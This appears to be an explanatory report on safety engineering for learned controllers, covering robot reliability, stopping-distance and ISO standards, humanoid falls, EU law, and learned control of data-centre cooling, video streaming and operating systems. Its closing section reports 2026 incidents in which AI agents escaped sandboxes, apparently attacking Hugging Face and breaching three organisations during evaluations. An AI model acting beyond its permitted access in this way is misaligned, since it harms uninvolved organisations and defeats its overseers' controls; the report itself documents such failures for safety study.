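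In the best-known demonstration, a robot made espresso for 13 hours. In *Sergey Levine*, an interview in The Peterman Post, Levine says the robot made a few mistakes, such as spilling coffee grounds, and cleaned up with a cloth. But a person gave it a new instruction about every five minutes, or roughly 156 in total, including one to clean the machine. The run shows that the robot could carry out short tasks for a long time, but it doesn't show that the robot could run a café unsupervised.

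The published accounts also differ on how long the demonstration lasted. In its announcement, _π*0.6_ (2025), Physical Intelligence says the robot made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., a span of 18 hours.

The method is cautious in some respects, since the policy stays fixed while the robot collects data and exploration relies mostly on small random variations and human corrections. However, the reward is based on time and failure, with no separate penalty for unsafe outcomes, so dropping a metal coffee holder on the counter receives the same penalty as dropping it on someone's foot. The team can also make the model favour actions labelled as good more strongly during use, but Amin and colleagues found that high settings can lead to overly aggressive movements.

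In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that Ultra, one of the companies that use its models, had let a robot pack real customer orders for a full shift with 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The robot used an earlier version of the model, without RECAP, so the result is better evidence about learned control in general than about RL.

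### The cases that success rates miss

Levine says that getting from 95 percent reliability to nearly 100 is not yet solved. For safety, the problem is harder than these percentages suggest, because a success rate does not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. Most failures in box assembly occurred because the robot ran out of time, which is harmless. Suppose a robot fails in 200 of 1,000 attempts, and two of those failures could injure someone. Further training might eliminate 100 of the timeouts but neither dangerous failure, which would halve the failure rate without reducing the risk of injury.

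A completed movement can also create a danger that appears only later. Levine describes a robot that was supposed to put kitchen utensils in a drawer. The robot could not open the drawer, so it opened the oven next to the drawer and started putting the utensils in there. Someone could later turn on the oven without looking inside.

More general models also make it harder to predict which situations will cause trouble. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* (2026), one of Physical Intelligence's newer models made a passable attempt at using an air fryer, although its training data contained only two relevant recordings. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, said it was very hard to trace where such knowledge comes from, "or where it will succeed or fail".

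Domain randomisation does not solve this problem, because it varies only what the simulator already contains. A warehouse policy may have trained on thousands of combinations of friction, load and delay, but if the simulator has no plastic wrap, none of them includes a loose strip from a pallet winding around a wheel. Random pushes may have taught the robot to cope with a sudden tug, but not with a wheel that no longer turns. Once engineers have seen this happen, they can add plastic wrap to the simulator. Until then, they can find the fault only by running the robot on real floors, and they need thousands of failure-free hours to show that such faults are rare.

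## Physical safeguards, standards and law

Physical safeguards can limit the harm from failures that engineers did not foresee, such as loose plastic wrap jamming a wheel. A fence keeps people away from the robot whatever the policy does, and a stop button works whether the cause is a bad reward, a broken sensor or a gap in the simulator. Factories relied on such safeguards long before anyone trained a controller.

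### Barriers, distance and force

The simplest safeguard is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Fences take up floor space and prevent the robot from working alongside people. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics says nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own "10-by-20" plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

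Where people and robots share a floor, sensors can replace the fence. In *speed and separation monitoring*, a laser scanner or camera measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that person can reach it. To find the distance it needs, engineers add an allowance $c$ to the earlier stopping calculation for the warehouse robot:

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c$$

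Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the reaction time, $t_s$ the stopping time and $b$ the braking distance. The allowance $c$ covers measurement errors and a hand that reaches ahead of the body. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, with a braking distance of 0.2 metres. In those 0.5 seconds the person covers 0.8 metres, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres during it. With 0.2 metres of allowances, the total is 1.3 metres.

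Slowing the robot shortens this distance, but only up to a point, because the person keeps walking. With the same brakes, reaction time and allowances, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.78 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.30 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.64 m |

A slower sensor means the robot must keep a larger gap from people. If a camera system takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a person instead of 0.1, the robot moving at 1 metre per second needs a gap of 2.08 metres. The formula also assumes that people walk. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the robot needs a gap of 2 metres even with the faster sensor.

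IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* distinguishes two kinds of contact between a robot and a person. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot traps a body part, such as a hand against a table. In *transient* contact, it pushes a body part that can move away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad surfaces such as the side of an arm.

Padding helps because it spreads the contact over a larger area and gives the robot more distance to stop. If the moving part of an arm weighs 10 kg and travels at half a metre per second, it has 1.25 joules of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 5 millimetres takes an average force of 250 newtons, but stopping it within 2 centimetres of foam takes about 63 newtons. With the same foam, stopping the 300 kg warehouse vehicle from full speed would take an average force of about 17,000 newtons, so that vehicle has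 to stop before it touches anyone.

BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the international standard ISO 10218-1, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because even a gentle robot arm can injure someone if it is holding a knife. Engineers can validate only the whole application as collaborative, including the tool, task and workplace.

### How often a safeguard may fail

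A scanner can stop detecting people, and a relay can stick and keep the motors powered. The functional safety standard ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels for such dangerous failures, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the permitted ranges:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit as an interval, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | One in about 1.1 years |
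| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | One in 11 years |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | One in 38 years |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | One in 114 years |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | One in 1,140 years |

Level d therefore permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This figure used to be called the "probability of dangerous failure per hour". According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, it is called an average frequency in the revised standard, with no technical change.

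A thousand robots running nonstop accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. If each had one protective function just inside level d, about nine of these functions could fail dangerously in a year. An injury would follow only if someone needed the protection before anyone noticed the fault. The level describes only the safeguard, so a policy may drive a robot towards people many times a day without affecting the level, as long as the stop works each time.

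ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, applies these levels to particular functions. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the finished application. For safety-related control functions in general, the 2011 edition required level d and a *category 3* design, in which no single fault disables the protection. For example, either of two relays in series can cut the power, so the robot can still be stopped if one sticks.

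The 2025 edition largely drops this blanket rule. IBF Solutions lists default levels from Part 2:

| Function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Stops the hazards that a protective device, such as a scanner, guards against | d |
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions | c |
| Reduced speed | Keeps speed at or below 250 mm/s | d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when the operator doesn't hold a switch in the right position | d |

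The emergency stop probably has a lower level because it is a backup that works only if someone notices danger and presses a button, whereas people rely on the protective stop every time they approach the robot. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Sources disagree on whether the list is binding. IBF Solutions calls the annex informative, while IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, calls it normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it.

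The new edition also gives designers more choice in how they build a safeguard. Markus Winter says in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot controls maker KEBA, that category 3 is no longer mandatory if the failure rate is low enough. This could permit single-channel designs. But Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

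Very weak robots now form a separate class with lower requirements, usually level b. ELE Times gives the thresholds as less than 10 kg, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons. This matches Levine's case for light hardware, but a lot of useful work needs more than 50 newtons. For example, lifting a 6 kg box takes about 59 newtons.

ISO 10218 covers only some of the robots that share space with people. BSI's edition restricts it to workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people present are working adults. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the official summary of Part 1, excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. A table in BSI's edition marks the EU's requirements on hazards from a machine's mobility as "not covered". The warehouse vehicle would instead fall mainly under ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks.

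### Keeping the policy out of the safety channel

A protective function has its own path from sensor to motor, which engineers call the *safety channel*. On the warehouse robot, a certified scanner sends distances to a small safety controller, which can cut the drive power whatever the policy commands. The policy can drive the robot below the safety channel's speed limit, but not above it. As with the Simplex architecture, the team can retrain the policy without redoing the safety case for the stop, as long as the new policy doesn't change the speeds, loads or stopping distances that the stop depends on. Unlike a fallback controller, a simple safety channel doesn't have to steer the robot.

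Learned controllers fit poorly in this channel. In a blog post for the IET, a professional body for engineers, Jelizaveta Konstantinova says ISO 10218-1 is based on predictable behaviour, inherently safe design and systematic risk reduction. AI introduces new kinds of faults, such as gaps in the training data and distribution shift.

The usual calculations also assume that parts fail more or less at random. Two relays in series are much safer than one because they rarely stick at the same time. A neural network that fails on a particular kind of input, such as a worker in a reflective jacket, will probably fail whenever that kind of input recurs, so adding a second copy makes the system almost no safer. Proving level d by testing alone would take millions of hours.

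The draft specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to extend safety engineering to AI components. As Konstantinova describes it, teams would analyse the new faults these components introduce and measure performance statistically, with representative data and stated confidence levels. An AI monitor would check for declining performance in service, and people would be able to supervise the system. This could eventually give learned components a recognised role in safety functions, but teams would still need enough data to reach the stated confidence levels.

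Keeping learned components out of a safeguard also has a drawback. A simple scanner measures an object's distance but cannot distinguish a toddler from a pallet, so the robot has to stop for both. Some companies therefore want safeguards that use more information. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Samuel Reeves of Fort Robotics describes combining the robot's sensors with others mounted around the workspace, so that the robot receives a person's location and pose. Recognising people and their poses in camera images usually relies on neural networks, so learned components become harder to keep out of a safeguard as it needs more detail about people.

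### When stopping makes the robot fall

Cutting the power is a good safeguard for a robot on wheels or bolted to the floor, because brakes can hold it still, but a humanoid needs powered motors to stay upright. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns in Mint's report that one could "fall over and crush you".

An 80 kg robot that is 1.7 metres tall and topples like a stiff rod releases about 670 joules, roughly twice the energy of the loaded warehouse vehicle at full speed. Its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. The danger zone around the robot has a radius of at least 1.7 metres, even if it was standing still when the power failed.

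A humanoid can instead stop walking, stay balanced and perhaps sit down before its motors switch off. But the protective function then includes the tilt sensors, leg motors and balance controller that keep the robot upright. If the balance controller is a learned policy, that policy becomes part of the safety channel. The team could write a conventional controller for sitting down, but it would have to work mid-step, with a heavy box in the robot's arms or with one joint broken.

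Neura Robotics, a German company, has designed its 80 kg humanoid 4NE1 to fall less dangerously. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if, for example, a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, he said, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. A vertical collapse should endanger a smaller area than a topple, although it still releases much of the same energy. Mint's report of his claim includes no test results. Reger's example is a hard case because a locked knee could keep one leg straight while the other folds, tipping the robot sideways.

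Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, avoids the problem by putting long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall", which is plausible only within limits on load, reach and acceleration. The low, heavy base makes a fall much less likely, and the robot can stay upright without power, but a load at the end of a long arm can still tip it. If a 100 kg robot's centre of mass is 0.3 metres inside the edge of its base, a load 1.2 metres outside that edge tips it once the load exceeds 25 kg, even when the robot is stationary.

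Nvidia has announced a safety system that interprets sensor data about hazards and decides whether the robot may continue. Amit Goel, who heads the company's robotics ecosystem, describes a "safety brain" and a "functional brain" that exchange information often, with software that lets the two run together. He does not say whether they use separate computers. If they share hardware or an operating system, a fault there could disable both. Frequent exchange may let the robot respond more sensibly than one that relies on a scanner that can only stop it, but it also gives errors more ways to spread from one part to the other. Goel's account does not establish that the system meets a particular performance level.

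In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without barriers. Earlier Digits had to stay behind barriers. The company says that AI algorithms and new sensors detect people nearby, and that the robot can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives light and sound signals before it moves. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in two seconds, so if the robot took that long to sit, it would have to start well before the person came within reach.

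The Bloomberg article in Claims Journal mentions no outside certification of Digit 5. It reports that Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. This is useful evidence about reliability, but it appears to come mostly or entirely from earlier models that worked behind barriers, so it cannot show how well the new model avoids people standing next to it.

Other companies rely on less powerful machines or on keeping people away. Brad Porter says the wheeled robots made by his company, Cobot, move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip. Noble Machines wants to send two-legged robots to sites that are dangerous for people, such as those with toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. This can reduce the total risk to workers even if a robot sometimes falls, as long as it replaces them and nobody has to stand beside it.

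### Accidents and a lawsuit

Mint reported two widely shared mishaps, in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. It gave no cause for either, so its report is no basis for blaming a learned policy. A remote operator, a pre-programmed routine or a hardware fault could also explain such events. A policy could even have worked as intended if the kick was part of the dance and the child was standing too close, in which case the missing safeguard was enough distance between the robot and the child.

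Humanoid makers say they know of no case in which a humanoid has seriously injured or killed someone. These companies have an interest in saying so, and they may not have heard of every injury. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that working beside humanoids is safe, because few humanoids have worked beside people yet. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory, for example, work inside a plexiglass cage.

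Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure AI dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

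Thubron gives further details of the complaint in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep into a steel refrigerator door. According to him, in the same month the company closed a large investment round, it "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors.

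Figure AI denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his claims in court. No ruling or settlement appears to be public, so both accounts remain untested. In the reported allegations, Gruendel does not attribute the refrigerator damage to a learned policy. If the damage occurred as he describes, it shows how much force the robot could apply, whatever caused the malfunction.

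### Standards for robots that balance

Robots that need power to stay upright do not yet have a safety standard of their own. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in June 2026, so experts were still commenting on the text. It covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, on balancing wheels or in some other way. According to Mint's report, the panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

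The draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover homes, restaurants or public dance performances. It also excludes underground use and corrosive or explosive surroundings, so it would not cover all the hazardous places that Noble Machines has in mind. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, is to follow.

Prospective buyers can therefore ask for compliance with existing standards, but those leave important gaps. A study group at the engineering association IEEE spent more than a year identifying them. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, describes its three areas of work:

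- **Classification:** which physical abilities, behaviours and uses determine the rules that apply to a robot.
- **Stability:** how to measure balance, test falls and predict when one is likely.
- **Interaction with people:** how to make shared tasks safe, make the robot's behaviour understandable and train users.

Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International led the group. In slides titled *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he names stability as the main safety concern and writes that no current standard fully addresses it. He proposes that some organisations develop ways to measure stability while others set rules for what a robot must do when it loses balance. Both are necessary, because a rule that a robot must "fall safely" means little without an agreed test, and a designer cannot tell from a stability score whether the robot should sit, step aside or drop its load.

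Prather also argues that existing standards neglect untrained users and the expectations that a humanlike body creates. A visitor may assume that a robot with a head and eyes has noticed them when its sensors have not detected them. The concern is reasonable, but the slides don't measure how often this mistake leads to accidents. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

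In September 2025, Prather expected standards to take another 18 to 36 months, or until between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that companies would not be able to deploy humanoids safely alongside people before then. Agility's plans for Digit 5 will test that view. A company can show that a machine is safe without a dedicated standard, but it has to choose its own tests and persuade customers that those tests are sufficient.

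### EU law and changes after sale

Standards are usually voluntary, but a machine must meet the requirements of EU law before its manufacturer may sell it. If the manufacturer follows a *harmonised standard*, the machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that ISO 10218:2025 became a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026 under the Machinery Directive of 2006. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. For robots sold after that date, the presumption will apply only if the standard is also recognised under the new regulation.

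The Regulation requires an independent body to take part in assessing any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The phrase clearly covers a component that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. A learned policy that only chooses how to pick up boxes, with a conventional safety channel around it, does not trigger this requirement by itself, so manufacturers have another reason to keep learning outside the channel.

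Manufacturers must also assess the risks of any changes in behaviour that they intend the machine to undergo after sale. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. The Regulation requires records of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, and records of safety-related decisions by software to be kept for one year. Investigators could use such records to find out whether an update preceded an accident, which is unclear from the published accounts of the 2026 mishaps.

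Unplanned changes can count as a *substantial modification*. Roughly, this is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

Suppose a warehouse operator installs a retrained policy that chooses better routes at the same speed. The required separation stays at 1.3 metres, and the existing safety channel still provides it. But if the operator also raises the top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, the required separation grows to 2.64 metres. The scanner's protective zone is then too small, and the safety controller needs new settings. Although both changes are software updates, the second is much more likely to count as a substantial modification.

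Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if its provider defined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose, requires a new assessment. Providers must also monitor their systems in use.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Since the Machinery Regulation also covers learned safety components, a robot maker has to check which of the two laws governs a particular requirement.

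The technical standards are less explicit about retraining. The clause headings of ISO 10218-1 cover instructions for changing or adding component parts, but none refers to learned software. ISO's summary of the draft for balancing robots doesn't mention learning or updates. The draft on AI in safety functions comes closest to addressing retraining because it treats monitoring after deployment as part of the safety work.

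A retrained policy can also become more dangerous without changing anything that a safety channel measures. For example, an update could make a kitchen robot offer knives blade first. This change will trigger a reassessment only if the manufacturer included the handover of sharp objects in its original risk assessment and tests every update for it.

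## Learned controllers in data centres, networks and software

Learned policies also run cooling plants, choose the quality of streamed video and allocate computing power. Their mistakes usually waste electricity or time and seldom injure anyone. Operators can often undo these mistakes, for example by cooling the water in a cooling system again after a policy has let it get too warm.

Computer systems also tend to leave more time to notice a bad command. Suppose a plant removes 1 megawatt of heat through a loop that holds 50 cubic metres of water. If a bad command cuts the cooling by 10 percent, the water warms by only about 0.14 °C in five minutes. The warehouse robot makes 3,000 decisions in that time. Computer systems also log large amounts of data, and they usually have a tested default rule because another controller ran them before anyone trained a policy.

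The main added danger is scale, because one update can reach thousands of machines within minutes. Suppose a company runs 10,000 servers that each handle 100 requests a second, and a new policy makes one request in 1,000 fail. If engineers need five minutes to notice and restore the old version, 300,000 requests fail. If they had first released the policy on 100 servers, only 3,000 requests would have failed. The small release would also have given a clear warning, with about 600 failures in the first minute compared with 60 if the normal rate is one in 10,000. A robot fleet might need thousands of hours to produce comparable evidence.

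Releasing a learned controller to only a few machines can miss faults that appear only when many machines behave the same way. A policy that sends data too aggressively may perform well on a few servers because other traffic slows down to make room, then overload the network once every server uses it.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment, and data-centre operators decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent. The operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the system act directly.

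Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how it works. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and the system selects the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety constraints. It has eight safeguards:

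| Safeguard | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Estimating uncertainty and discarding doubtful actions | The networks predict badly in unfamiliar conditions |
| Checking each action in the cloud and again on site | One list of constraints is incomplete, or a command is wrong on arrival |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | The plant keeps following an outdated command |
| Continuous monitoring | An approved action still leads to a violation |
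| Automatic switch to a neutral state | A violation continues while people work out what to do |
| Smooth transfer of control | The switch itself jolts the equipment |
| Conventional rules as a backup | The plant has no controller once the AI is off |
| Human override at any time | Operators notice a problem that the checks miss |

The on-site check works much like a robot's safety channel. The companies also limited the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allows, which gives up some of the possible savings.

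Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 percent. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to additional training data, but they compare the system with historical performance, so changes in equipment or workload could explain part of the gain. They call its operation safe and dependable but do not report how often it violated a constraint or handed control to the backup.

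*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed RL, because it may instead use predictive control, which uses a model's forecasts to choose actions. The safeguards would work the same way in either case.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much more detail about a system whose algorithm resembles the one in Google's data centres. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested the system on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

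Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and pump flow. It first generates up to 100,000 combinations that satisfy 59 fixed limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then predict, for each combination, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and 24 other quantities, such as the highest water temperature. If $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions for one of these quantities, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $u$ the upper limit, the controller keeps the combination only if

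$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.2 °C. A combination with a predicted peak of 6.9 °C and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C passes, but one with a predicted peak of 7.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.4 °C fails because the networks' predictions differ too much. The controller usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin for uncertainty. In 5 percent of decisions, it instead tries a promising combination whose effects are less certain.

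That makes about 14 experiments a day, all within the predicted limits. If the warehouse robot experimented on the same share of its decisions, it would run an experiment every two seconds. The safety margin is also thin by robotics standards. If $\sigma$ matched the true prediction error and the errors followed a normal distribution, a combination that only just met the predicted limit would exceed the actual limit about 16 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues accept small violations of the predicted limits, which is reasonable for water temperature but not for a robot's distance from a worker.

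The team alternated between the learned controller and Trane's default rules for three months at each site, usually switching daily. They discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the other building, and it satisfied the constraints about as often as the default rules. This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past data. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, so they may not hold for a whole year.

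The plant ran on its default rules until an operator switched on the learned controller. It went back to them if the controller violated a constraint by too much or found no permitted combination of settings. Sometimes there was no such combination because the constraints contradicted one another. The facility managers had never needed to write down their constraints so precisely. Either company could also switch the controller off whenever it was uncomfortable with the controller's decisions, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

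The logs were plentiful, but the default rules had kept many settings the same throughout, so early networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the other measurements alone. Although their average error was still low, Luo's team found the fault with what it called *model unit tests*. One test changed the number of running chillers from two to one and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. The team combined a few dozen such relationships into a score, which became the main criterion for releasing a new model. The networks could learn some relationships only when the team trained them on the learned controller's own data and left out ten times as much data from the default rules.

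Disagreement between sensors caused a subtler problem. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 1.1 °C higher than the one in the main pipe, and the controller learned to compensate by requesting warmer water. This saves energy as long as the main pipe's thermometer is right. If it reads too low, the water is too warm even though no violation appears in the data. The learned correction also becomes wrong when a technician recalibrates the chiller's thermometer, and stays wrong until daily retraining corrects it.

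It is hard to tell how many operators used learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the trials by Luo and colleagues as two field experiments, not a long-term deployment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

### Returning to a default rule in unfamiliar conditions

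In video streaming, a program chooses the picture quality of the next few seconds of video according to the state of the network. Pensieve, a policy trained with RL, picks one of six quality levels for each four-second segment. Its reward rises with picture quality and falls when playback stalls or the quality changes abruptly.

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared Pensieve with a simple rule that chooses video quality based on how much video the player has already downloaded. The tests used speeds recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four artificial data sets. Pensieve beat the rule whenever its training and test data came from the same source. In the 30 combinations where the sources differed, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

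The team then added three alternative ways to detect unfamiliar conditions and switch to the rule:

- **Novelty detection** compares recent network speeds with those in the training data.
- **Policy disagreement** compares the choices of five separately trained policies.
- **Value disagreement** compares five networks that predict the future reward of a single policy.

All three methods improved Pensieve's average and worst results in the mismatched tests. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, although its detector took less than eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each extra policy. Value disagreement achieved the highest single result because it sometimes let Pensieve continue in unfamiliar conditions that it could handle.

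On average, policy disagreement performed worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained policies can find different but equally good strategies, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. The alarm threshold then has to be high, and the detector misses real trouble. The same problem could arise in robotics, where two good policies may pass an obstacle on different sides. Networks that predict stopping distance, by contrast, should agree because there is one correct answer.

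The protected versions did worse than Pensieve alone in familiar conditions, though still better than the rule. To avoid false alarms, novelty detection also waited for three unfamiliar readings in a row before switching. That delay might give a viewer a few badly chosen segments, but at ten readings a second it would let the warehouse robot move 45 cm closer to whatever is in front of it.

Mobile networks leave less time for a decision, with control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes the leading proposal for using learned policies there as a monitor with a verified fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. An attacker who falsifies the measurements both components receive could mislead them together, much as one faulty camera can mislead both on a robot.

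### Searching for faults in network policies

Detecting unfamiliar conditions does not help when a policy behaves badly in familiar ones. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) therefore used a solver to search for input sequences that make a policy break a stated requirement. They examined Pensieve as well as Aurora, a learned policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet.

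| Policy | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Eventually change the sending rate when the network is excellent | No violation in sequences of up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate when the network is excellent | Violated: it can cut the rate to the minimum and stay there |
| Aurora | Lower the rate at once when many packets are lost | Violated: it can keep the rate unchanged |
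| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate when many packets are lost | No violation up to 8 steps; longer searches ran out of time after 24 hours |
| Pensieve | Eventually leave the lowest quality when downloads are fast | Violated in videos of 12 to 36 seconds |
| Pensieve | Eventually choose the lowest quality when downloads are slow | No violation in sequences of up to 8 steps |

Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve stays at the lowest quality because its reward penalises stalled playback so heavily. The warehouse robot stands still for a similar reason, because its collision penalty is very large. Eliyahu and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the violations, because they had to change part of Aurora's network and retrain it before the solver could handle it, and because some of the systems already include rules that override bad decisions.

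Each violation comes with an example that engineers can add to the training data or cover with an override rule. Retraining may then cause other violations. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) checked versions of Pensieve saved at different stages of training. One requirement was that the policy must not lower the video quality by several levels because the network is slightly faster. Later versions failed some checks that earlier ones had passed, and the final versions still had a few violations.

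The checks covered ranges of inputs instead of single examples. Most finished when limited to the middle 80 percent of each input's range, but many more timed out on the full range. With 19 variable inputs, these middle ranges together contain only about 1.4 percent of the possible combinations. They also leave out extremes such as a nearly empty video buffer, where a bad decision matters most.

A smaller network was easier to check. With about 27,000 parameters instead of 103,000, it earned almost the same reward, and the checks left about 45 percent fewer questions unanswered. Where a smaller network performs equally well, a team can therefore use it to make a policy easier to check.

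### Guardrails inside the operating system

An operating system constantly decides which program to run next and which data to keep in fast memory. ACM SIGOPS's *LDOS* argues for using learned policies to make these decisions, because fixed rules contain assumptions about hardware and workloads that no longer hold. The kernel, the core of the operating system, makes many of these decisions, and a fault there can affect every program on the machine.

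In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose *guardrails*, which engineers could compile into monitors that run inside the kernel. For example, a guardrail could restore the default memory policy if the learned one kept discarding data that programs soon needed again. Their slides sum up the sceptics' view as "Keep Your Damn Models Out of My Kernel!" and list unsafe decisions on unfamiliar inputs, extra computing time and opacity as objections. Guardrails mainly address the first objection, and monitoring itself adds some computing time. The proposal explores a design and its open problems, so it is not yet evidence that guardrails work in practice.

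*Polymorph* (2026) restricts what the adaptive part can change. A fixed program in the kernel makes the individual decisions, and a separate *tuner* reads system statistics every two seconds and adjusts a few parameters. A language-model agent writes both programs once, but the system uses no language model while it runs. For memory, the tuner changes one parameter at a time, and for scheduling it chooses among three settings.

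If a learned tuner can choose only among three settings, engineers can test each one before release, which they could never do with every output of a large network. They would still need to test the six possible switches between settings, because a system that is stable under each setting may behave badly if it keeps alternating. The restriction also prevents the tuner from finding a better policy that uses other settings.

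### Language-model agents that use tools

Companies also use RL to train language models to run code, browse websites and change files. The actions these agents try during training are real commands, so if the training environment is connected to outside systems, exploration can affect people uninvolved in the training. Developers therefore run the agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that serves the same purpose as a fence around a robot.

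In 2026, this isolation failed several times. OpenAI found in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

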